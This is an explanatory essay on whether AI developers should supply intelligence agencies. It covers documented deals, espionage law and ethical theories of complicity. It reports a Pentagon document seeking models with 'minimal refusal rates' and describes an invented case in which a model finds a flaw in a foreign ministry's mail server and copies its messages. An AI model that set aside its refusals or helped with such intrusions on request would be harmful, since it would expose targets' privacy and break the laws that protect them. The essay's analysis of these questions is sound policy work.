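# Should AI developers serve intelligence agencies, including their own government's espionage?

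## What do intelligence agencies do, and what can AI developers supply?

An intelligence agency is a state body that collects and analyses information for its government, much of it secret. Part of its work is espionage, which means obtaining another state's or organisation's secrets without its consent. Nearly every state does some of this. In the past few years, developers of the most capable AI models have begun to supply them for such work. Most of the documented cases are American. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, stated in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) on the US government's classified networks, the separate computer systems that hold secret material. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according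 to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

Much intelligence work is reading and listening. On 10 September 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, picked up two messages in Arabic containing the phrases "tomorrow is zero hour" and "the match begins tomorrow". CBS News reported that nobody translated them until 12 September, the day after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. They ranked as "high priority" but not "top priority", according to *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September* (Buncombe, 2002). A same-day translation might have changed nothing, since the messages gave no time, place or method, and intelligence officials were unsure even afterwards whether they referred to the attacks.

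The House and Senate intelligence committees' *Joint Inquiry into the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001* (2002) found that American agencies overlooked some significant items in a "vast stream of data" and failed to see the importance of others. Some of these failures had nothing to do with language. The CIA, for example, knew that two al-Qaeda associates were travelling to the United States but did not put their names on watchlists.

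At that time, agencies relied on linguists to review such material. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005), FBI linguists sort through thousands of hours of telephone calls to find the few that matter. They have to catch coded words and hints, because callers may suspect that someone is listening. There were too few linguists for the work. Citing a later audit, the website Privacy SOS reports that the FBI had not listened to 1.2 million of its 4.8 million hours of foreign-language audio and had not reviewed 14.2 million of its 46 million electronic files. The bureau had also missed its hiring goals in 12 of 14 critical languages.

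A language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to translate, summarise and answer questions, can help analysts work through this backlog. Software can transcribe the audio, translate the transcript, sort the results by subject and show a person the items most likely to be useful. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, already does much of this with small language models, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. The models turn spoken Arabic into Hebrew text, so army commanders in the West Bank who know no Arabic can read raw intercepts without waiting for the unit's language centres.

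Larger models can do more. The NSA had sophisticated search tools by 2013, but Just Security points out that a large language model can also combine information from thousands of documents and use what it learned in training to interpret slang and allusion. The FBI needed its linguists for a similar skill. An officer could ask whether two people had ever met instead of guessing at keywords.

A language model's answers can be wrong. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, told +972 Magazine that they often make no sense. The magazine's intelligence sources were more concerned about the number of arrests that the tools made possible in the West Bank, and one described a division commander who simply wanted 100 arrests a month. A shortage of translators had limited both what the agency could learn and how many people it could act against.

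### The stages of intelligence work

*How the IC Works*, the official guide to the 18 US intelligence organizations known as the Intelligence Community, divides their work into six steps.

1. Planning: the president and other policymakers set priorities.
2. Collection: agencies gather raw intelligence from human sources, intercepted signals, imagery, maps, technical measurements and public material such as newspapers.
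3. Processing: staff decode, translate and organise what has come in. The 2001 messages waited at this step.
4. Analysis: analysts weigh the material, add context and write assessments.
5. Dissemination, or reporting: the assessments go to decision-makers, for instance in the President's Daily Brief.
6. Evaluation: agencies check their products for relevance, bias, accuracy and timeliness.

The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* gives only five steps and has no separate one for evaluation.

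AI has a use at every step. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties group, quoted officials' aim of "ubiquitous AI integration in each stage of the intelligence cycle" in a request for NSA records. CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said that AI tools would help analysts draft key judgments and check drafts against the agency's professional standards, and that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He said that people would still do the thinking. An NSA official similarly said in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* that staff give final approval that AI systems comply with the law.

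In practice, intelligence work is less orderly than the six steps. Analysts notice gaps in what they know and ask for more collection to fill them, so a tool that a developer supplies only for analysis might still affect whom the agency watches next. The ACLU suspects that the NSA may also use AI more directly, to select new surveillance targets.

### Kinds of work, and who does it

Collection and analysis raise different issues for a supplier. Collection is the step that intrudes on someone, by tapping a line or recruiting an informant. Analysis works on material the agency already holds, some of which is public.

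Foreign intelligence is information about foreign states, organisations or people that an agency collects for national security or policy. Domestic surveillance is the monitoring of people inside a state, or of its citizens, by that state's own agencies. American surveillance law gives special protection to "U.S. persons", mainly citizens and lawful permanent residents. In practice, foreign intelligence and domestic surveillance overlap, because foreigners talk to Americans and the NSA's store of foreign intercepts includes a great many of Americans' emails and calls.

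Counterintelligence is defence against other states' spies. It can involve checking a government's own staff, watching foreign diplomats or feeding false information to a hostile service. Nearly all of the recorded audio that the FBI had not listened to, about 1.1 million hours, came from counterintelligence work.

Unlike all of these, covert action aims to change events abroad while hiding the government's part in them. An agency might secretly fund a political movement or sabotage a factory, and information may help it do so.

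An offensive cyber operation means entering or disrupting another party's computer systems without permission. It can serve either purpose, since the same break-in lets an agency copy files or wreck the machine. AI models complicate matters further because they are good at finding flaws in software. GovExec describes an unreleased Anthropic model that had found thousands of them. Anthropic gathered a consortium to repair critical software with the model's help, but an attacker could have used the same findings to break in.

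A handful of agencies recur in the debate:

- The NSA supplies foreign signals intelligence to American policymakers and military forces. It also has a cybersecurity mission, which includes helping private companies to defend themselves. It belongs to the Pentagon.
- The CIA runs human sources overseas, often undercover, and analyses intelligence from all the American agencies. It is also the main American agency for covert action.
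- GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and a close partner of the NSA.
- Unit 8200 intercepts communications for Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. Many of its targets are Palestinians under Israeli military rule, who fit neither "foreign" nor "domestic" comfortably.
- China's Ministry of State Security combines foreign espionage, counterintelligence and political security at home, tasks that the United States divides among several agencies.

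### How closely a developer can be involved

In the most distant arrangement, a developer sells an agency the same product it sells to everyone, and may not even know of the sale. OpenAI refused to give Israel's Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit install it on an internal, offline system. The Israeli army later bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, +972 Magazine reports. An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025) found that the army made heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models after the Hamas attack of October 2023. An Israeli intelligence officer described using Azure to search large stores of text, for example to find people giving one another directions, which the army could then match against its own targeting systems. OpenAI said that it had no partnership with Israel's military, according to the Business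 and Human Rights Resource Centre, which can be true even if the army uses its models every day through Azure.

A developer is more involved when it permits an agency to do what it forbids others to do. Its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models, applies to the public, but a government contract can contain an exception. An exception does not by itself change how the model behaves. When reporters at The Intercept, an American news outlet, asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, it refused. An agency with a lawful need for such answers would want a different model.

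Some developers therefore build custom models. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a Pentagon contract document that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The document lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security, and defines them as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the phrase comes from a draft and that it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says that no active contract contains it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The contract that OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. The Pentagon seems to have wanted a model that seldom refuses, but what OpenAI agreed to build is unknown.

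A developer can also supply staff. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that under the February contract, OpenAI places engineers within the military to help staff install and use its system. The engineers may go to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in each region. Under the July 2025 contracts, which the article also describes, all four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy and take part in simulated crises, and the Pentagon could brief them in return on its missions and threats. These are military contracts rather than a spy agency's, though their intended uses include intelligence analysis.

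The nearest equivalent inside a spy agency is at the NSA, where about half a dozen Anthropic engineers reportedly work on using a model called Mythos in offensive cyber operations. Tom's Hardware, in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, attributes this to the Financial Times, which cited anonymous sources. Curry (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the engineers show NSA officials how to use the model and build custom applications for them.

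A developer would be most closely involved if its staff helped with a live operation, working on a particular target as events unfolded. There is little public evidence of this. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that American commanders used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, but the use of a model in an operation does not show that its developer took part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of one strike, which killed 120 schoolchildren, that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a role. A developer can be deeply involved in preparing a system and still be unable to see how the customer uses it.

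### Why the customer's name is not enough

A single decision about whether to work with the NSA would cover too wide a range of activities. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, the coding that keeps internet traffic private. The administration asked the companies to pause that work, and the NSA published guidance on moving to stronger encryption. The companies' help to a spy agency thus led to a warning that lets everyone protect their secrets better.

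The NSA also examines AI models before their release and occasionally slows their release, VandeHei reports. It has a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). It also wants AI for its own analysts, and its cybersecurity chief expects work that now takes days or weeks to go much faster (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Access for one purpose may well help with another, since a tester who learns that a model can break into networks has learned something useful to an attacker.

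A contract with a department that doesn't look like an intelligence agency may still cover intelligence work, because the 18 American intelligence bodies include offices in the Treasury, the Department of Energy and the Drug Enforcement Administration. To know what it is helping with, a developer has to ask what the task is, whose information the agency is using and what could happen to those people as a result.

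The relationship between the agency's government and the developer's own also matters. A developer's own government can regulate it, buy from it and punish it. In March 2026, for example, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of covered contracts. In April, while the designation was still in dispute, Ellis said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain its use of AI. A federal judge overturned the designation in August. A home government's agencies may also have power over the developer's fellow citizens.

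Allied governments have less power over a developer than its own government does, but their intelligence agencies often work together. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exchange intelligence in an alliance called the Five Eyes, and American agencies have similar ties with many other foreign services. Intelligence that one agency finds with a model's help may reach the others. Allies also spy on one another, usually without admitting it.

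For American developers, rival states' agencies are mostly a theft risk rather than potential customers. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, writes that foreign spies now target AI companies and that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA in response. VandeHei reports that one fear among American intelligence officials was that China would steal the companies' work on encryption. For a Chinese company, though, the NSA is the foreign threat, and the Ministry of State Security belongs to its own government.

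## Is spying on other states legal?

No general treaty bans spying on another state in peacetime, yet almost every state punishes people who spy on it. Chesterman (2006), in *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold War*, describes the attitude behind this as "we and our friends merely gather information; you and your type violate sovereignty". He sees little prospect of a treaty, because most governments would not accept the limits they would like to impose on others.

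Whether an act of espionage is legal depends on whether one applies the law of the state that spies, the law of its target, or international law, which consists mainly of treaties and of customs that states accept as binding. A state's own law usually allows its agencies to spy abroad, and the target's law usually makes the same act a crime. Mitchell Rogovin, special counsel to the director of the CIA, told Congress in 1975 that espionage is "nothing but the violation of someone else's laws". This is a practical problem for an AI developer whose contract lets the government put a model to "any lawful use", because an operation that is legal under US law can be a serious crime in the country where it takes effect.

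### Three views of international law

In *The Unresolved Equation of Espionage and International Law* (2007), Radsan, a CIA lawyer from 2002 to 2004, sorts scholars of peacetime espionage into three camps.

Some writers argue that international law permits espionage because no rule prohibits it. Geoffrey Demarest, a US Army officer, calls it an unfriendly act that breaks no international law. Roger Scott, a Navy lawyer, links it to self-defence, arguing that a state facing a clear threat may need secret information to protect itself.

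Other scholars argue that espionage is unlawful, at least when conducted on the target's territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission. Quincy Wright argued that spying breaches the duty to respect other states' territorial integrity and political independence. Manuel García-Mora called it an "international delinquency". Ingrid Delupis limited the point to agents a state secretly sends into another country, and added that such spying is not an international crime like genocide or torture.

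The remaining camp holds that espionage is neither lawful nor unlawful. Daniel Silver and Frederick Hitz, both former CIA officials, take this view, and so does Radsan, who advises lawyers to accept that espionage is beyond the law and move on. Christopher Baker gives a reason to leave espionage's legal status as it is, which is that spying lets states check whether others are keeping their agreements, for instance on nuclear weapons.

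Radsan objects to the view that espionage is legal, arguing that if it were, no state should prosecute spies. This doesn't seem to follow, because, as Chesterman points out, a state can prosecute spies to make spying on it riskier, without claiming that the other state has broken international law. Lubin describes espionage as a liberty that other states need not tolerate. On that view, a state may try to steal secrets, and its target may try to stop it and jail the spies it catches.

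Many scholars infer that custom permits spying that would otherwise breach sovereignty, because almost all states spy. A customary rule needs consistent practice by states and a belief among them that the law allows or requires the practice. *Out of the Legal Wilderness* (Navarrete and Buchan, 2019) finds neither element. Most spying is secret, so it cannot count as the public practice that forms custom. When their spying comes to light, governments deny it, refuse to comment, call it a mistake or plead national security, but rarely claim a legal right to spy.

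The American response to the Soviet shooting down of a U-2 spy plane in 1960 fits this description. The US government first suggested that the plane was a weather aircraft and denied any deliberate attempt to enter Soviet airspace. It could not maintain this story once it was clear that the pilot was alive. The United States did not protest the shooting or the pilot's trial.

Navarrete and Buchan make a good case against a general permission to spy, but they do not claim that there is a general ban. They would judge each act by the rules on that kind of conduct, and think it a mistake to ask whether espionage as a whole is legal. Forcese (2011), in *International Law and Intelligence Collection*, likewise treats legality as depending on where and how a state spies. A state may listen to foreign radio signals from its own territory or photograph another country from a satellite, but it may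 not fly a reconnaissance plane over that country without consent, as the International Court of Justice held in 1986 in Nicaragua's case against the United States. This approach suits a developer best because a developer helps with particular acts.

### Copying data from a distance

AI models are most likely to help with remote spying, where the law is least settled. The CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, brought together the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under the manual's Rule 32, quoted in the CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, though the method may. The experts agreed that an operation can breach sovereignty if it causes physical damage or, in some cases, stops computers from working. Most thought that copying data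 does not breach international law, however serious the loss of secrets.

Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, rejects the majority's view, arguing that the ordinary rule on sovereignty has never required damage. A plane that crosses a border without permission breaks the rule even if it harms nobody. In 2023 the United States called a Chinese surveillance balloon a clear violation of its sovereignty without alleging any harm. In February 2024 the African Union, which has 55 member states, likewise said that a state violates another's sovereignty when it targets data on servers in that state's territory, whatever the effects.

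Terry also counts France, Iran, China and Russia on this side, though his evidence for China and Russia is thinner. Both objected to a convention on cybercrime because one article sometimes lets a state access data in another state without that other state's consent. But in the lecture *International Law and Cyberspace*, Visek (2025), then the US State Department's acting legal adviser, recalls that Russia questioned 25 years ago whether existing law applied in cyberspace at all, and says that it still makes versions of the argument. Both countries are also known for very large cyber espionage operations, as Terry acknowledges.

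Britain takes nearly the opposite position from the African Union. Its attorney general said in 2018 that no specific rule forbids interfering with another state's networks unless the interference amounts to a prohibited intervention, which requires coercion. France, Germany and Canada disagree with Britain.

By early 2026, 27 of NATO's 32 members had published views on international law in cyberspace, individually or through the European Union, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. Most treat sovereignty as a legal rule that a state can violate, while Britain, with some American support, treats it as a guiding principle. In practice, most would find a breach if an operation does substantial harm and none if its effects are negligible, and would judge anything in between case by case.

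Several recent statements are stricter or less clear. Just Security describes Austria's 2024 position as expansive on both sovereignty and espionage. In its 2026 position paper, the Government of Slovenia writes that unauthorised intrusions may violate sovereignty if they "affect data or services essential for governmental functions". Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so it is debatable whether copying affects the data. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea also published positions in 2025. An agency that quietly copies files from abroad can therefore find support in the views of most NATO allies, but its actions are illegal under the African Union's interpretation of the law.

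### Rules that do restrict spying

Some rules apply to particular places, people or kinds of information. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), a host state may not enter an embassy without consent, open its diplomatic bags or search its archives. *The Legality of International Espionage* treats these as definite limits but argues that other peacetime spying is lawful. Diplomats must use lawful means to learn about the host country. If one is caught spying, immunity generally prevents prosecution, and the host can only expel the diplomat.

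Privacy law protects people rather than governments. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with people's privacy and correspondence. States dispute whether this protects foreigners abroad, because another article obliges each state to respect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this as two conditions that must both hold, so a person in another country has no claim against the NSA. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, says a state also owes these duties to people abroad who are under its power or effective control. Slovenia agrees, and would adapt that test for cyberspace. Intercepting someone's email gives an agency some power over that person, but it is much less clearly "control" than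 holding them in a cell.

*Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* arose from Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosure that GCHQ collected communications in bulk from internet cables. In 2021 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided that bulk interception can be compatible with the right to privacy, but that Britain's safeguards had been inadequate. A minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the interception. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms that analysts would use, and staff could search for a named individual without prior internal approval. The court considered the intrusion more serious as an agency moves from collecting messages to selecting and reading them. This is relevant to AI tools, which could let an agency examine far more of what it collects.

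*Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (2023) concerned Joshua Wieder, who lived in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, who lived in Berlin. Both believed that British agencies had intercepted their communications. The British tribunal that hears complaints against the agencies had refused to consider theirs because they were not in Britain. The European Court held that the interference with privacy takes place where an agency intercepts, searches and uses the messages, which was in Britain, so both men could rely on the European Convention on Human Rights.

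The ruling was based on what happened inside Britain, so it is narrower than Slovenia's reading, which applies the Convention to all surveillance abroad by European agencies. The same reasoning might cover an agency that breaks into a server in Asia and reads the files in London, but the judges did not decide such a case. The Convention also does not bind the United States.

*Confronting and Adapting* (Deeks 2016) explains why rules that protect individuals may succeed more than rules that protect states. A government can defend its secrets and retaliate when another state steals them, while an ordinary person can do neither. Deeks proposes a sliding scale, with states interpreting the law strictly when their targets have no connection with a government and more loosely when they spy on one another. She writes that Britain already behaved much like this. It applied human rights law to bulk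 surveillance, but in her view it surely did not think that other states' territorial rights prevented it from recruiting agents in those states.

A state may nonetheless have some right to confidentiality. In December 2013, Australian intelligence officers seized documents and data from the Canberra office of a lawyer for Timor-Leste. The two countries were in arbitration over an oil and gas treaty, and Timor-Leste alleged that Australia had bugged Timorese government offices during the negotiations. In *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), the International Court of Justice ordered Australia to ensure that nobody used the material to Timor-Leste's disadvantage, and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers about the dispute.

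LSJ's *Timor-Leste v Australia* infers that the Court accepted a state's right to deal confidentially with its legal advisers, at least while the state is settling a dispute. But the Court's order was interim, so Timor-Leste had to show only that its claimed right was plausible. The parties settled, and the case ended in 2015 without a final judgment or a ruling on the bugging.

The most detailed rules on spies apply in war. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907 and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an army may use spies, and the enemy may punish those it catches in disguise, though only after a trial. Soldiers who gather information in uniform are not spies. If a spy rejoins his army and the enemy captures him later, it must treat him as a prisoner of war and may not punish him for the earlier spying. Chesterman notes that the spy is thus personally liable, while the state that sent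 him is not. In 1949 a Dutch court contrasted this with peacetime spying on a state's orders, which it described as an international wrong for which that state is answerable.

### A worked example: a foreign ministry's email

Suppose the NSA wants to read the email of a friendly country's foreign ministry. Engineers from an American AI developer, working at the agency's offices in Maryland, adapt a model that finds a weakness in the ministry's mail server. The agency uses the model to enter the server, copy messages, translate them and pick out the most useful. The case is invented, but CCDCOE's *Scenario 02*, an exercise for lawyers, has similar facts.

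If the United States is the spying state, its own law would probably permit the operation. The main federal statute against hacking exempts lawfully authorised activities of US intelligence agencies, and the surveillance statutes give foreigners abroad little protection. The engineers would still need to know that the agency had authorised the work, because the exemption covers the agency's activities, not everything a contractor does on its premises. In Britain, a minister's authorisation under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 can remove liability in British courts for acts abroad.

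A state's own law sometimes restricts its spying abroad. In 2008 the Federal Court of Canada refused the country's intelligence service a warrant to investigate abroad, because the work would infringe other states' sovereignty and probably break their laws. Parliament amended the statute in 2015 to let judges authorise activities abroad without regard to foreign law. An operation they authorise can still be illegal in the country where it takes place.

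Breaking into the ministry's server is almost certainly a crime under the target country's law, and the engineers who built the tool could face charges for helping, even if they have never visited the country. International law lets a state punish foreigners for certain offences against its security committed abroad, and Chesterman cites an authoritative summary of American foreign relations law that lists espionage among them. An American authorisation would be no defence in that country's courts unless local law recognised it.

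Most of the Tallinn experts would find no breach of sovereignty if the model only copies messages, but the African Union would find one. The experts' answer could change if the model crashed the server or disabled it to cover its tracks. How a developer trains and tests such a tool can therefore affect whether the operation is lawful under international law, particularly if the model chooses its own steps once inside. The ban on intervention would probably not apply, because secretly copying messages does not coerce anyone.

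The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects an embassy's archives and official correspondence. A ministry in its own capital is not an embassy, but its server is likely to hold messages to and from the country's embassies, including the one in Washington. As that embassy's host, the United States owes it the strongest duties of confidentiality. The agency could avoid some of the legal risk by excluding embassy traffic, but that may be the most valuable material.

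The ministry's employees might also complain about the loss of their own privacy. They would have little chance against the United States, given how it reads the Covenant, but a better chance against Britain if GCHQ had read the messages on British soil.

If an AI company's work for American intelligence breached international law, the American government would be mainly responsible. According to ComplexDiscovery, NATO allies agree that a state cannot escape responsibility by using contractors. This rule does not protect the company or its staff from foreign courts.

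The United States has prosecuted company employees accused of hacking for a foreign government. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged eight employees of the Chinese company i-Soon, along with two Chinese police officers, over years of hacking. Prosecutors said the company worked for China's Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Public Security, and billed the ministries roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Its targets included the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia. The following month, Chinese police offered rewards for help catching three people they described as NSA agents, whom they accused of attacking computer systems at the Asian Winter Games.

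An engineer indicted abroad for working with an American intelligence agency is fairly safe at home, since the United States is very unlikely to extradite someone for that. Travelling to a third country would be riskier. Many extradition treaties exempt political offences, and lawyers have traditionally counted espionage as one, but prosecutors can charge computer intrusion instead. The engineer may also be unable to defend themselves fully, because American secrecy law would forbid disclosing the agency's orders.

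The company has more to lose if it has offices, customers or data centres in the target's country. Police could search its premises, courts could fine it, and the government could ban its products. Private parties may also sue. When the messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone-hacking software to governments, in an American court, NSO argued that its customers' state immunity also protected it. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2021. In 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut this to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. The immunity ruling rested on American law, and other countries may treat contractors differently, but a developer cannot assume that its government's immunity will cover it.

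The danger to staff is greater in war. In Slovenia's view, civilians who carry out cyber operations meant to affect an enemy's military activity may be taking a direct part in hostilities, and would lose their legal protection from attack while doing so. Slovenia adds that such civilians should know the legal consequences, so a developer would need to explain these to its staff before they agreed to the work.

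### What "lawful" can mean in a contract

A contract with a spy agency can hardly define "lawful" by the target's law, because that would forbid most of the espionage the agency exists to carry out. The contract could refer to international law instead, but unless it specified a view of sovereignty and privacy, the parties might disagree about whether spying on the foreign ministry's server is lawful, as the Tallinn experts and the African Union do.

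*Intelligence Communities and International Law* reports that Britain asserts that its agencies comply with international law, while the United States implies that some of its agencies' actions may not. American legislation bars a president from authorising a covert action that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute, but the provision does not mention treaties or customary international law. If an American contract does not define "lawful", the word most naturally means lawful under American law.

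In practice, a contract clause that permits any "lawful" use will often permit whatever the government's own lawyers believe American law allows. Courts have few chances to correct those lawyers, because the targets of secret surveillance seldom learn of it. *Big Brother Watch* reached court only because Snowden had leaked documents, and the Grand Chamber ruled eight years after the leak. The law can also change during a contract, as it did in Canada, and the clause would then permit whatever the new law allows.

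A developer can make the contract more precise by naming the statutes that apply and the date of the version that counts, or by requiring the agency to confirm in writing that it has authorised an operation. The contract could also forbid particular acts, such as entering an embassy's systems or destroying data, without settling whether international law forbids them. The government might agree to pay the company's legal costs and any foreign judgments against it, but it could not promise that another country would not arrest one of the company's engineers.

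## Is it wrong to help a state spy, and does it matter which state?

Spies lie, read other people's letters and persuade officials to betray their governments. Most people would condemn a private citizen for doing any of this, so a state that does it needs a better justification than permission under its own law. Few philosophers have tried to give one. Fabre (2024), in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, counts Immanuel Kant among the handful of major Western philosophers who wrote about espionage. Kant condemned it as an "infernal art".

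Helping with a justified intelligence operation is usually justified too. A developer that helps with a wrongful one may share some of the blame, and how much depends on what it contributed and what it knew.

### When spying is justified

In *Spying through a Glass Darkly* (2022), the Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that a state may spy only to prevent violations of fundamental rights, meaning rights to the freedoms and resources people need to lead a flourishing life. The spying must also be necessary, proportionate and likely to work. A state that can meet these conditions may have a duty to spy. She considers it wrong to spy in support of an unjust invasion or in the "naked pursuit of economic interests".

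According to Parry's review of *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, Fabre thinks spying needs a justification because political communities have a right to keep secrets. This right comes from their members' rights to security and to democratic self-government. People can lose its protection if they are responsible for an unjust threat to others. Someone blameless may still have a duty to accept some burden to help people in danger. If neither applies, a much greater good can override the right.

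A state may also have a duty to spy when it needs intelligence to avoid wronging people. Fabre imagines leaders who collect no intelligence about an area where their drones operate, knowing that the drone operators will kill civilians as a result. The leaders wrong both the civilians and the operators, who end up killing civilians despite believing that they must not. A model that helps analysts tell civilians from fighters could help a state fulfill this duty, though better analysis can also lead to more arrests, as it did with Unit 8200's tools.

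Bellaby (2021), in *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, starts from a long-running body of argument about when war is permissible and adapts six of its tests:

- The threat must be serious enough to justify the harm that the spying may cause.
- A legitimate authority, representing the political community, must approve it.
- The agency must use the method for its stated purpose, without a hidden political, economic or social aim.
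- The expected gains must outweigh the harm.
- The agency must try less harmful methods first.
- It must distinguish legitimate targets from other people.

Spying differs from war in that an agency often has to investigate people before it knows whether they are dangerous. Bellaby proposes a "ladder of escalation", in which an agency may begin with a mild method on thin evidence, then use a more intrusive one or drop the person, depending on what it finds. He counts damage to society among the harms of spying, for instance when surveillance falls mostly on minorities and alienates them.

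David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, and Mark Phythian, a politics professor, use a similar list in *Principled Spying* (2018), but add a reasonable prospect of success. They also replace "last resort" with necessity, because agencies collect intelligence all the time, while states go to war only at particular times. Miller's *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2021) also argues that the rules of war fit intelligence poorly.

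These writers agree on much but differ over authorisation. In November 1939 Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a German scientist at Siemens, gave the British embassy in Oslo detailed information about Germany's military electronics. Nobody had authorised him. Fabre thinks he was justified, so she does not treat authorisation as part of what makes spying right. Omand wants authorisation because a parliament or court can later examine a recorded decision. A developer has the same practical interest in authorisation, since it can rarely judge an operation for itself.

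### Deception, privacy and the people recruited

Deceiving people usually means using them for one's own ends, which is much of what troubled Kant about it. In reply, Fabre imagines an agent who befriends guerrillas planning an attack and reports what they tell him. She argues that the guerrillas have forfeited their right not to be deceived.

Her answer is less comfortable when the agent moves in with a guerrilla commander whose family has done nothing wrong. Fabre first held that the agent may deceive the relatives only as a side effect of deceiving the commander. The philosopher Lars Christie objected that the agent may deceive them deliberately, because they would endanger him if they discovered who he was. Fabre now accepts this, which greatly widens the group of people an agency may lie to, since almost anyone close to a target might expose a spy.

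Fabre argues that only a human observer can violate privacy, so software that searches millions of messages and shows analysts a few of them leaves most people's privacy intact. According to Parry, Fabre's main objection to mass surveillance is that biased software places most of the burden on groups that are already disadvantaged, an objection that would not apply to unbiased software. Omand similarly thinks that storing data does not meaningfully infringe anyone's rights. In his review of *Principled Spying*, Michael Skerker calls this too blithe, since an agency can only read what it has stored.

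Language models make Fabre's and Omand's views harder to defend. Older software could flag a message for a person to read, but a language model can write an account of a stranger's friendships, debts and illnesses. It seems odd to say that nothing has happened to the stranger until an analyst opens the file. Fabre notes that an agency holding bulk data could choose to watch a whole population, and that AI may now provide the analytical resources it used to lack.

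Spying can do the most harm to the people agencies recruit. Randall (2020), in *The Justification for Harm and Intelligence Ethics*, lists blackmail, deception, torture and false romance among the methods that agents sometimes use. Fabre considers a case in which a foreign service threatens to expose an official's affair with another man, in a country where homosexuality is a crime. She thinks the threat may be permissible if it makes him do what he already had a duty to do, even if carrying it out would be wrong. But she would never permit the service to send its own agent to seduce him. She considers such sex rape, because he would consent to it under a false belief about who his lover was.

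The damage can also spread beyond the recruit. *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Informer* accepts Fabre's argument that pressing people to betray their side can be justified, but says a proper assessment must include the wider effects on society, particularly in insurgencies. A model that searches personnel files for officials with debts or secrets would make such recruitment easier, although the developer might see the work as data analysis.

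### How much blame a supplier shares

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to judge people who contribute to someone else's wrongdoing. In a 2017 précis, they define complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, a wrong that another person commits. A contributor is complicit if they act voluntarily and know, or should know, that they are contributing to a wrong, even if they don't want it to happen.

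Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes their measure of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

"Badness" means how bad the main wrong is, and "shared purpose" means how far the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the formula shows how they interact. A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not responsible for it, and so is not to blame. A supplier interested only in revenue has no shared purpose with the wrongdoer, but can still be blameworthy under the first half of the formula.

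Responsibility depends on what the helper knew, and Lepora and Goodin include what it could and should have found out. Secrecy may prevent a developer from learning about a particular operation, but the developer can still ask what kinds of work an agency does, what laws govern it and how it has behaved before. A developer that signs an "any lawful use" clause without asking such questions cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

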